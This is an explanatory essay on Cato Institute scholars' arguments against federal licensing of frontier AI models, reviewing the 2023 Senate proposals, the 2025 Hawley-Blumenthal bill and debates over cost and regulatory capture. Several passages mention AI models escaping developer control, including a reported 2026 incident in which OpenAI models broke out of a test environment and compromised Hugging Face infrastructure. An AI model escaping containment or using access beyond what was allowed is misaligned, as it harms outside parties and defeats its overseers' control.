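# Cato Institute scholars' case against federal licensing of AI models, 2023–2025

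## The licensing proposals and the Cato scholars who opposed them

Between 2023 and 2025, technology scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C., argued against requiring companies to get a federal license before they build or release powerful artificial intelligence models. The chief critics were Jennifer Huddleston and, later, Matthew Mittelsteadt. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, and Microsoft endorsed it nine days later. In September, two senators, one from each party, made it the first item in a framework for AI legislation. Congress has never enacted it. The Cato scholars prefer a light-touch approach, in which courts and agencies apply existing law to specific harms and nobody needs permission before a release.

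### What a license is

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a government license to build or release a covered AI model, and officials can refuse or withdraw that license. The proposals mostly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

Suppose a company has just finished training such a model. Under a licensing regime, it must apply to an agency and wait for permission to release the model, which the agency may refuse. Under a registration rule, it files some details with the government and carries on. A disclosure rule requires it to tell users or the public certain facts, such as where its training data came from or what the model does badly. Mandatory testing requires the company to test the model or let someone else test it. A bad result blocks the release only if the law also sets a pass mark and has an official enforce it, which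 makes the test a license in effect. Under a liability rule, the company releases the model when it likes and pays only if a court holds it responsible for an injury.

Proposals mix these tools, and people in Washington use the terms loosely. The useful question about each proposal is whether it lets anyone in government refuse permission, and on what grounds.

### The three proposals of 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements" without much detail, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness which reforms they would carry out as king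 or queen for a day.

Altman answered with three proposals. He wanted a new agency to license any developer whose work passed "a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the license. He wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. He also wanted to require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody can build a nuclear plant without permission, and asked whether it should be able to put a company out of business. Altman said that it clearly should.

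The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs, in which a developer would have to argue that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she conceded when Graham pressed her that some tools might need a license.

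Altman offered two ways to decide which models would need a license, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which summarized the hearing for clients. An agency could impose heavier requirements as models grow in size, or it could set thresholds of capability, such as the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents. He thought capability was the better test. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for when models approached artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, rather than for what models could do at the time, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

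That left much undecided. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski said she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal, which did not fit existing laws.

On May 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* (Smith 2023) and added some of the missing detail, including a new regulator to run the regime. He divided the industry into layers and proposed licenses for the most capable models and the data centers that run them. For applications, the products that people use, he thought existing law would mostly be enough, which is close to what the Cato scholars say about AI in general.

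To license a model, a developer would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and put it through extensive testing by its own staff and outside experts, with several checkpoints along the way. The license would cover both training and release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. A data center operator would need a separate license, which would depend on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly compliance with export controls. In sensitive cases the operator would also have to know who its customers were, as banks must under money-laundering rules, and it might have to report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run. Smith added this layer to help with enforcement, because frontier models need huge, specialized facilities, which a regulator can find more easily than software.

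Smith agreed with Altman that capability was the better measure for a licensing threshold, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write it into a rule. He suggested starting with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He warned that this was an imperfect proxy and would probably not last, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computation. Separately from the license, he supported a public registry of high-risk AI systems and promised an annual transparency report from Microsoft, neither of which gives anyone the power to stop a release.

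Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and ran GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on its own cloud. Brookings, in *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, treated the industry's new support for regulation as a breakthrough, since some of these companies had once been hardline opponents. Huddleston's view of whom a license would help was less favorable to the companies.

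Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, published in September 2023, is a short outline of what a law should contain. The version from Blumenthal's office opens with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The regime covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The framework sets no compute or capability threshold.

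The senators' proposal was broader than Altman's in two ways. Altman had said that licensing was not meant for the models then available, but the senators named one of them. Their proposal also covered facial recognition systems, which can be small, specialized and far from the frontier.

A company would have to register information about its models, and its license would depend on maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and adverse incident reporting. These conditions govern how the company operates, and the framework has no equivalent of the tests that Altman wanted models themselves to pass. The framework also leaves unclear whether the licensing body could refuse a license, which senators would have had to settle before writing a bill. The sentence on scope requires companies only to "register", and the framework gives no grounds for rejecting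 an applicant or revoking a license. However, the body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which would serve little purpose if every applicant received one.

The senators included strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between agencies and industry. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. The Cato scholars and many economists raise the risk of capture as an objection.

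Blumenthal and Hawley's plan combined a licensing regime with alternatives to licensing. Senator Blumenthal's office listed lawsuits by people harmed by AI systems, a clarification that Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post) does not cover AI, disclosures about training data and accuracy, a public database of models and incidents, and export controls.

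### The 2025 bill: approval or participation?

Two years later the same senators introduced a bill, this time with Hawley as lead sponsor: the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938. Unlike the framework, the bill sets a numerical threshold. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros; the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation). The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This partly addresses Smith's worry that a compute threshold would become outdated, though any update would have to wait for Congress to act.

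Commentators disagree about what the bill would do. It would create a license if, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports, a company could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria and would pay a fine for each day the model ran without government clearance. But according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill would give the Energy Department no authority to oversee developers. The reviewer nonetheless called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would have to hand over information or pay a penalty, and predicted that active regulation would certainly follow.

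Section 4(a) of the bill requires developers to take part in a new evaluation program at the Energy Department and to supply the materials that the secretary requests, which may include a model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training). Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with 4(a). Breaking either rule carries a fine of at least $1 million a day.

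Under Section 5 of S. 2938, the department would offer classified testing, attack the models as a skilled adversary might, and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill sets no passing score and doesn't have an official approve or reject models. A developer whose model performed terribly could still release it after receiving the report. Release therefore depends on taking part, and Nextgov's "clearance" is not in the bill. In the terms set out above, the bill combines mandatory testing with compulsory disclosure to the government, and punishes companies that refuse by banning the release of their models.

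The U.S. Senate text, however, does not define what it means to "participate", sets no deadline for the department to finish an evaluation, and lets the secretary request whatever is "necessary to carry out the program". A developer that has not answered a request is arguably out of compliance and so barred from release. An energy secretary who wanted to delay a model could probably do so by making more requests. This power to obstruct is real, but it is a side effect of loose drafting that a court might well read narrowly, whereas Altman's agency would have had the power to refuse outright.

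The bill treats licensing as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing requirements, and update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for managing superintelligent AI, up to and including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The prediction in Chemical Facility Security News is therefore the stronger complaint for opponents of licensing, since the bill would have officials design a license even though it would not create one.

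The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. In February 2026, AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed the bill as proposed, and the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action after the referral. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The scholars and their texts

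Huddleston takes a legal approach to technology scholarship and is particularly interested in how administrative agencies handle new technology. She was a technology policy research fellow at Cato when she testified in 2024. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston* now lists her as a senior fellow there and an adjunct at George Mason University's law school. Her three most relevant texts are of different kinds, and only two are about licensing.

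- June 12, 2023, comments to a federal agency. Huddleston (2023), in *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy*, answered a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department. She objected to licensing on the ground that it favors incumbent firms, and proposed soft law instead: voluntary standards and best practices that government, industry and others agree on. She wrote four weeks after Altman's testimony and three months before the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, so her target was the general idea.
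- September 18, 2023, commentary. Huddleston wrote Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) for a libertarian magazine, soon after the framework came out. She named a new agency and "a license for using AI" among the most concerning proposals in Congress. The phrase is looser than the framework, which would license the companies that develop models and not the people who use them.
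- March 21, 2024, sworn testimony in person, with a written statement for the record. The transcript is the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The hearing concerned President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which made some developers notify the government about their models and share test results. That is a reporting duty. Huddleston described the order as a move toward a "more permissioned" approach, and much of what she said would apply to licensing too, but she was not testifying on a licensing bill.

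Mittelsteadt changed employers during this period. He has degrees in economics, public administration and cybersecurity, and worked in healthcare IT before he turned to policy. In 2023 and 2024 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose page *Matt Mittelsteadt* now lists him as a former fellow. He had moved to Cato by 2025. The speaker page *Matt Mittelsteadt* from ITIF, another Washington think tank, gives Cato as his employer and lists an event on May 13 of that year.

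His work from 2023 and 2024 therefore belongs to Mercatus, and only what he wrote from 2025 on, as a Cato Institute fellow, counts as Cato's. The Mercatus work includes public comments urging a sectoral approach to AI accountability, in which each industry's existing regulator handles AI within that industry. It also includes policy briefs on critical infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and essays on AI bills in his newsletter, Digital Spirits. One essay discusses a "Senate Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks", which is separate from the similarly named Blumenthal-Hawley framework. A podcast on AI regulation from those years is easy to misattribute because it is on Cato's website, but the Cato Institute introduced him there as "of the Mercatus Center", with Huddleston speaking for Cato.

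None of it seems to be congressional testimony. The Mercatus Center's list of his work includes agency comments, briefs, articles, podcasts and even local radio interviews, but no appearances before Congress. His Cato biography doesn't mention any either.

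## The case for existing law over advance permission

Huddleston's case against licensing starts from how widely people already use AI. In a September 2023 statement on proposals to make companies disclose when a product uses AI, she pointed out that most bills define AI broadly enough to cover autocorrect, chatbots and translation software. If nearly every product carried such a notice, she wrote, consumers would tire of it and learn nothing. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, she wants lawmakers to regulate particular harms rather than the technology itself.

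This is a good argument against broad AI rules but a weaker one against a license for frontier models, because a licensing threshold of 10^26 training operations would not cover software like autocorrect.

Huddleston also doubts that officials can foresee what people will do with AI. In her June 2023 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), she cited the "pacing problem," that technology moves so fast that a rule may be out of date by the time it passes. She objected to licensing in particular because it presumes that applications are harmful until proven safe. That objection applies better to a license for each application than to Altman's proposal, which would let people use a licensed model in ways no official had considered. Still, his license would delay all of those uses until the agency had finished reviewing the model.

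She expects existing law to cover most of any harm AI causes. Laws against discrimination in lending, education and hiring still apply when a company uses software to decide. She quotes Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as saying that companies stay responsible when a black-box model makes their lending decisions. She compares AI to a hammer, which can do damage in the wrong hands but which nobody bans. She would clarify the law where it has loopholes.

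Some supporters of licensing accept part of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) noted that criminal impersonation, cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens are already illegal. But they thought that holding a company liable for recklessly releasing a model would probably require new legislation.

The rest of Huddleston's case is historical. In the 1990s, US policymakers presumed that the internet would be free from regulation unless someone proved it was necessary. Huddleston wrote for the Cato Institute in November 2023 that this approach was critical to American success, and that Europe had stifled its own entrepreneurs with red tape.

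American internet companies did pull ahead of European ones, but the comparison can't show that regulation was the reason. The United States also had far more venture capital and one large market with one main language. A licensing regime was not what held European companies back, because the European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorization for online services.

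In a later statement on data privacy, Huddleston said that Meta, Google and ChatGPT had all faced delays in launching in Europe, largely over how companies had obtained consent and whether they could delete personal data from a trained model. These delays are better evidence than the internet comparison because they involve AI itself and had an identifiable legal cause. But that cause was data protection law, which regulators applied to a new technology much as she wants American agencies to apply existing law. Strict general laws can evidently slow AI down even when no license is required.

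### Four principles and soft law

Huddleston's November 2023 piece for the Cato Institute turned this outlook into four principles for policymakers:

1. Review existing law before adding to it, and look for rules to remove as well as gaps to fill. In healthcare and finance, this could include "sandboxes", where companies try out products under relaxed rules.
2. Prevent a patchwork of state and local laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.
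3. Prefer education to regulation. People learned to be wary of doctored photographs, and schools can teach them about deepfakes.
4. Put guardrails on the government's own use of AI, particularly in law enforcement, while clearing away barriers to uses that would improve public services.

None of these deals directly with a company about to release something dangerous. The nearest thing in Huddleston's work is the soft law described in the NTIA comments. Working groups would draft standards and could formalize them so that companies share information. They can revise a standard much faster than Congress can revise a statute. They might also find old rules that deserve repeal, or conclude that a problem needs binding law. The weakness of this approach is that a company can ignore a voluntary standard.

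Preemption is the principle that affects legislation most directly. At least 25 states considered AI bills in 2023. Huddleston modeled federal preemption on home-sharing laws in some states, which stop cities from banning services like Airbnb but let them keep their rules on noise and trash. Under her approach, states could decide how their own agencies use AI but could not ban the technology or regulate it broadly.

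In a statement to Massachusetts legislators as a Cato fellow, Mittelsteadt argued that differing state laws can make people less safe. First, he said, they could confuse consumers. States have no agreed definition of AI, and tests of AI systems go out of date almost as soon as they appear, so each state's transparency rules would produce different labels and measurements, which consumers might misread or ignore. Second, burdensome or conflicting rules could keep safer technology off the market. He cited Waymo's figures for its driverless cars, which show 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, and said that nobody will use such cars if they can't legally cross state lines. He also said that one state's restrictions on AI tools that find and repair security flaws could leave a weak spot in systems that many states share.

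The argument about conflicting rules supports uniform rules, which a federal license would provide. Only the worry about burdensome rules counts against licensing, and driverless cars don't illustrate it well. Waymo built part of its safety record in California, which requires permits for driverless service. The permits did not prevent the safety benefit, though they may have delayed it.

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws without replacing them. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on them in May 2025, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, conceded that a preference for uniform federal rules probably improves the law on average, but argued that people should drop it when it stops serving its purpose. That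 seems right, since uniformity is worth less when it means having no rules.

### The objection to Biden's order

In her March 2024 House testimony, Huddleston objected to both the policy in President Biden's executive order on AI and the way he had adopted it.

She contrasted Biden's order with the approach of the Obama and first Trump administrations, which had mostly asked how government could help AI develop. The order instead nudged agencies toward regulation, even where it left the decision to them. She also objected to its use of the Defense Production Act, which she described as a law meant to help presidents meet a national security crisis. Biden had used the act to impose duties on AI developers while Congress was still debating what to do. She warned that authority is hard to take back once a president has claimed it, and that later presidents may use it for policies the original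 supporters dislike.

She overstated those duties when she said that the order made developers submit to government-run "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to Anderljung and Korinek, developers only had to report the results. Both support licensing, and they complained that the order did too little because it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

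Her objection to the method has held up better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, showing that a president can undo this kind of rule in a day. So people who wanted the reporting requirements to last had reason to agree with her that Congress should have written them.

### The exception for catastrophe

Huddleston does not oppose every rule that acts before harm occurs. In her September 2023 statement, she said that regulations should target harms or applications "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". She had made a similar exception in the June comments to the NTIA, for catastrophic and irreparable risks that were "likely to occur". A rule against a catastrophe has to work beforehand to be useful, so the exception implies that government should sometimes act before anyone is hurt. Neither document recommends a license even in those cases.

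Licensing advocates think that frontier models fall within it, or soon will. Their most detailed argument is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns of models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control, and gives three reasons why rules on particular uses would not be enough.

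Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data and find out afterwards what it can do, and users keep finding more. Anderljung and Korinek recount that researchers had been using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for nine months before anyone discovered that it did much better when asked to think step by step. Safeguards are also unreliable, because users find ways around them. Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. Releasing a model can be irreversible, most clearly because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied.

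Huddleston starts from much the same premise, that nobody can predict what people will do with a general-purpose technology. She concludes that officials should not try to decide in advance, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should test models thoroughly before release and that someone should check the results. Which conclusion is better depends on which mistake does more harm. People may die because a product is delayed, as Mittelsteadt says of driverless cars, but the product usually arrives eventually, whereas a pandemic can't be undone.

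The two sides also set different standards of proof. Huddleston's exception requires that catastrophe be likely or close to certain, while the white paper addresses models that *could* have dangerous abilities. Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. Under Huddleston's standard, the government would leave it alone, although the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. A standard that ignores the size of the disaster is hard to defend. But the 2 percent would be a guess, and an agency that can act on guesses can block almost anything. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek would require developers, who know more about their models than any regulator does, to show that the risk is acceptable. Huddleston objects to putting the burden of proof on developers.

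The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, supported the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, arguing that risk management "cannot be optional". Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) also noted that someone who misuses a model may be unable to pay for the damage. It proposed letting victims sue the developer as well, and holding developers liable without proof of negligence when their models cause more than $100 million in damage. Those are liability rules, so the case for a license has to rest on harms too large for even the developer to pay for, or on deaths, which money can't make up for.

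Advocates of licensing also doubt that companies will regulate themselves. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed such steps but thought self-regulation very unlikely to provide enough protection as more companies compete, since a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead. This is a fair criticism of soft law, but a binding safety standard with fines would address the problem without requiring a license.

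Anderljung and colleagues wrote in their white paper that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper therefore gives weak support to a framework that named GPT-4 as a model to license.

### Harm before release

The models of 2026 are more dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it supports the licensing advocates' argument about the severity of the risk, because the models damaged an outside company. It also fits poorly with Huddleston's comparison of AI to a hammer, which does no harm until someone swings it.

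A license to release a model would not have covered the breach, which happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally first. They suggested licensing development as well, which could require adequate security and a risk assessment before each training run. The government similarly requires a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. Microsoft's proposal would also have covered training. Even with a development license, an inspector might not have noticed what was wrong with OpenAI's test environment.

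Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has the same gap. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an article on the governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risk from AI, praises the bill for making developers disclose nearly everything about a model before deployment. But the article also calls for disclosure before training and internal use, arguing that a superintelligent system could threaten everyone before its developer had deployed it.

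Closing the gap with a license would require officials to supervise research on models that may never become products, and Huddleston's worry that technology moves faster than officials applies most strongly there. A duty to report serious incidents would be less burdensome, though it would take effect only after an incident had happened. According to LawAI, OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI regulators about the breach. LawAI also cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

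### Licensing the auditors

On June 4, 2026, the month before the breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft takes a middle course. It would license outside auditors but let developers release models without permission.

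It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to an assessment the Cato Institute published that month. Each developer would have to publish a report with every release and a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk and decides whether to deploy or use a model. Twice a year, an auditor chosen by the company would check these documents, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, would license and oversee the auditors. An auditor who suspected a violation could tell the US attorney general or a state attorney general, who could then take the company to court. Because the framework covers using models as well as deploying them, the audits could cover some of the internal activity that a release license misses.

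The draft would also displace state laws on AI development for three years, while states could still regulate how people use AI. Huddleston proposed a similar division in 2023, though she would have left the states less authority. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) described it as drawn from the draft. The bill keeps the independent audits and adds requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

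Cato's mostly favorable assessment of the June draft praised it for addressing most safety concerns without an overly prescriptive system of vetting before release. The assessment was more supportive of mandatory disclosure than Huddleston had been in her privacy statement. There, she preferred to let consumers and industry press companies for transparency, and warned that mandates could expose trade secrets and invite government pressure.

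Recent events help explain the change. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the government had used an export control directive to bar foreign nationals from using its newest models. To comply, the company suspended access for everyone. The Cato Institute described the episode as an informal, ad hoc evaluation and thought a rule published in advance would serve companies better. It also hoped that independent auditors would make it harder for officials to invent safety problems to block companies they disliked, but it worried that licensed auditors could also become a vehicle for regulatory capture. Perhaps its greatest concern was that most of the new system would expire after three years.

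## Would licensing protect the largest AI companies?

In her September 2023 article for Reason, Huddleston argued that a license would mostly help the companies that already lead the industry. She called licenses an especially "cronyistic" political tool. She also found it ironic that some of the senators behind the idea were among the loudest critics of concentration in technology. She gave four reasons:

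- Getting a license costs money, which large companies can more easily afford.
- Large companies can influence the requirements and use them to keep newer rivals out.
- An agency in charge of AI could interfere in nearly every industry, and an agency is easier to capture when the technology changes quickly.
- Start-ups might sell themselves to a larger company rather than deal with compliance.

### Baptists and bootleggers

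Economists have made versions of this argument for decades. In 1971 George Stigler argued that regulation is usually something an industry acquires for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and the customers don't notice.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why the public often supports such rules too. He argued that a regulation lasts when two groups want it for different reasons. His example was a ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists support because they think drinking is wrong and bootleggers support because it gives them a day without legal competition.

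Yandle applied the idea to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman made the Baptist's appeal when he warned that AI could do great harm, but OpenAI could also benefit like a bootlegger by helping to set the standards for everyone else. Yandle acknowledged that Altman's motives might be altruistic.

Yandle's article raises a problem for Huddleston's own proposals. He worries most about companies, officials and interest groups working out the rules together indefinitely, and he singles out regulatory sandboxes, where rivals can learn what each other is developing. Huddleston recommended sandboxes, and her soft law relies on working groups that include industry. A voluntary standard can't shut a rival out of the market as a licensing requirement can, but large companies can influence both in much the same way.

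### Licensing in other industries

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues reviewed evidence from industries that already require licenses. One study of 63 new drugs and biological products put the median cost of bringing one to market at $985 million. That figure overstates the cost of licensing because it includes research and development, some of which a careful company would pay for anyway. Another study found that makers of new medical devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents.

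Approval also takes time. The median review at the Food and Drug Administration took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard drug applications was 10.1 months, although some researchers think the agency got faster by accepting weaker evidence.

Studies of occupational licensing suggest that it can protect both incumbents and the public. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the occupations it covers and lowers the wages of comparable workers without licenses. Another study linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations, as Stigler would have expected. But Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which service improved after states began licensing previously unregulated health care work.

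The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the agency from 2013 to 2017, wrote in a February 2024 commentary for Brookings that these licenses had created quasi-monopolies. He wrote that the license holders had turned their economic power into political power and gradually worn away their duties to the public.

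Broadcast licensing is useful evidence about how licensees treat their regulator, but less useful about whether licensing would keep new AI companies out. Two radio stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so a spectrum license has to exclude somebody. But an agency could give an AI safety license to every developer that met its requirements.

### What a license would cost

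If a license cost a hypothetical $5 million in testing, paperwork and legal fees, a company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 50 percent of that revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent. If both companies need the license, Huddleston is right that the requirement favors the larger one.

But the smaller company probably couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. The license would add 3.6 percent to that bill. Its share of the full cost would be lower, since the $139 million leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

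Delay could matter more than the fee. If the review took 10.1 months, like the drug reviews of 2018, and the developer's capital cost 10 percent a year, waiting would cost nearly $12 million on the training bill alone. A start-up with one model would also have nothing to sell in the meantime, while OpenAI could keep selling its previous one. The wait might recur, since Guha and colleagues point out that developers update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license. Huddleston's argument seems to me stronger when it rests on delay than on expenses.

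The compute threshold would also protect small companies only for a while. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same training run would cost about $14 million, and the license would add 36 percent to that cost. Altman told senators in 2023 that the threshold might have to be lowered as developers found more efficient algorithms, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Lowering it would subject smaller companies to licensing even sooner. Officials could raise the threshold instead, but they would then exempt models as capable as the ones they used to license.

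The 2023 framework did not offer even this temporary protection, because it also covered facial recognition, which a small company can build for far less than $139 million. Huddleston's point about cost was therefore a good objection to that framework, but it is much weaker against a license that applies only above a high compute threshold.

### Exemptions for smaller developers

Altman had anticipated this objection at the May 2023 hearing, where he said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, and that Congress should avoid burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which let anyone download and modify their models. Marcus, who also favored licensing, warned in the same exchange that rules could keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing.

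Microsoft's president took a similar position six days before Huddleston's article appeared. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) told the Senate that a license should cover only a "discrete class" of highly capable models. He thought no new legislation was needed for most models, which do narrow tasks such as translating text or recognizing patterns in images. He acknowledged that Congress still had to consider the effect on open-source models. He also praised the senators' framework, despite its broader reach.

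Smith's proposal to license data centers raises a different competition problem, because developers of highly capable models would have had to use licensed facilities. The rule would have steered them toward Microsoft, which rents out computing power, and the few other operators able to meet the requirements. Start-ups could have had fewer places to train their models and paid more for computing power.

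### Who would influence the agency

Hawley himself warned in May 2023 that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Four months later, he and Blumenthal proposed allowing such lawsuits and also creating a licensing body, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

Those rules would do little to reduce the agency's dependence on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the industry. Blumenthal also warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without its own scientific expertise. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could even make hiring harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked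 for the companies that build them.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. A rule about staff conflicts of interest would have little effect on these channels. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding and more transparency.

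The experts interviewed mainly feared that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favor some goals over others. Huddleston worries about rules strict enough to keep competitors out. Both can happen, but the interviews suggest that the defeat of a licensing bill would not end the companies' influence and might result from it. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry can complain of capture to avoid regulation. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often capture happens.

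In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But a company applying for a license would deal with officials directly, and much of that exchange would probably be confidential.

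*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lends support to Huddleston's concern about an agency with power over the whole economy. It opposes a central AI regulator, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expects pressure from other groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, media companies and the health care industry. An agency might therefore protect law firms from AI rather than OpenAI from start-ups. A license limited to dangerous capabilities would give those groups less to lobby for than one that covered every high-risk use.

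### Concentration without a license

Another reply to Huddleston is that the largest companies will dominate with or without licensing. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required", according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. Booker was already worried about Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and Google's backing of Anthropic.

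In an April 2025 statement to a House antitrust subcommittee, Huddleston argued that early leaders often don't last. Nokia, Yahoo and MySpace prompted headlines about their dominance before better products overtook them. She described AI as a series of connected markets, from chips to models to applications, with competition in each. She wrote that Congress should keep barriers to entry low, and that antitrust action against the leading companies would be misguided because nobody yet knows how the industry will develop.

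The statement fits her earlier argument, though it doesn't discuss licensing. The more open a market is, the more a new barrier can damage it. Her examples show that a market leader can fall, and OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT. But her examples don't establish that a newcomer can still raise enough money to compete at the frontier.

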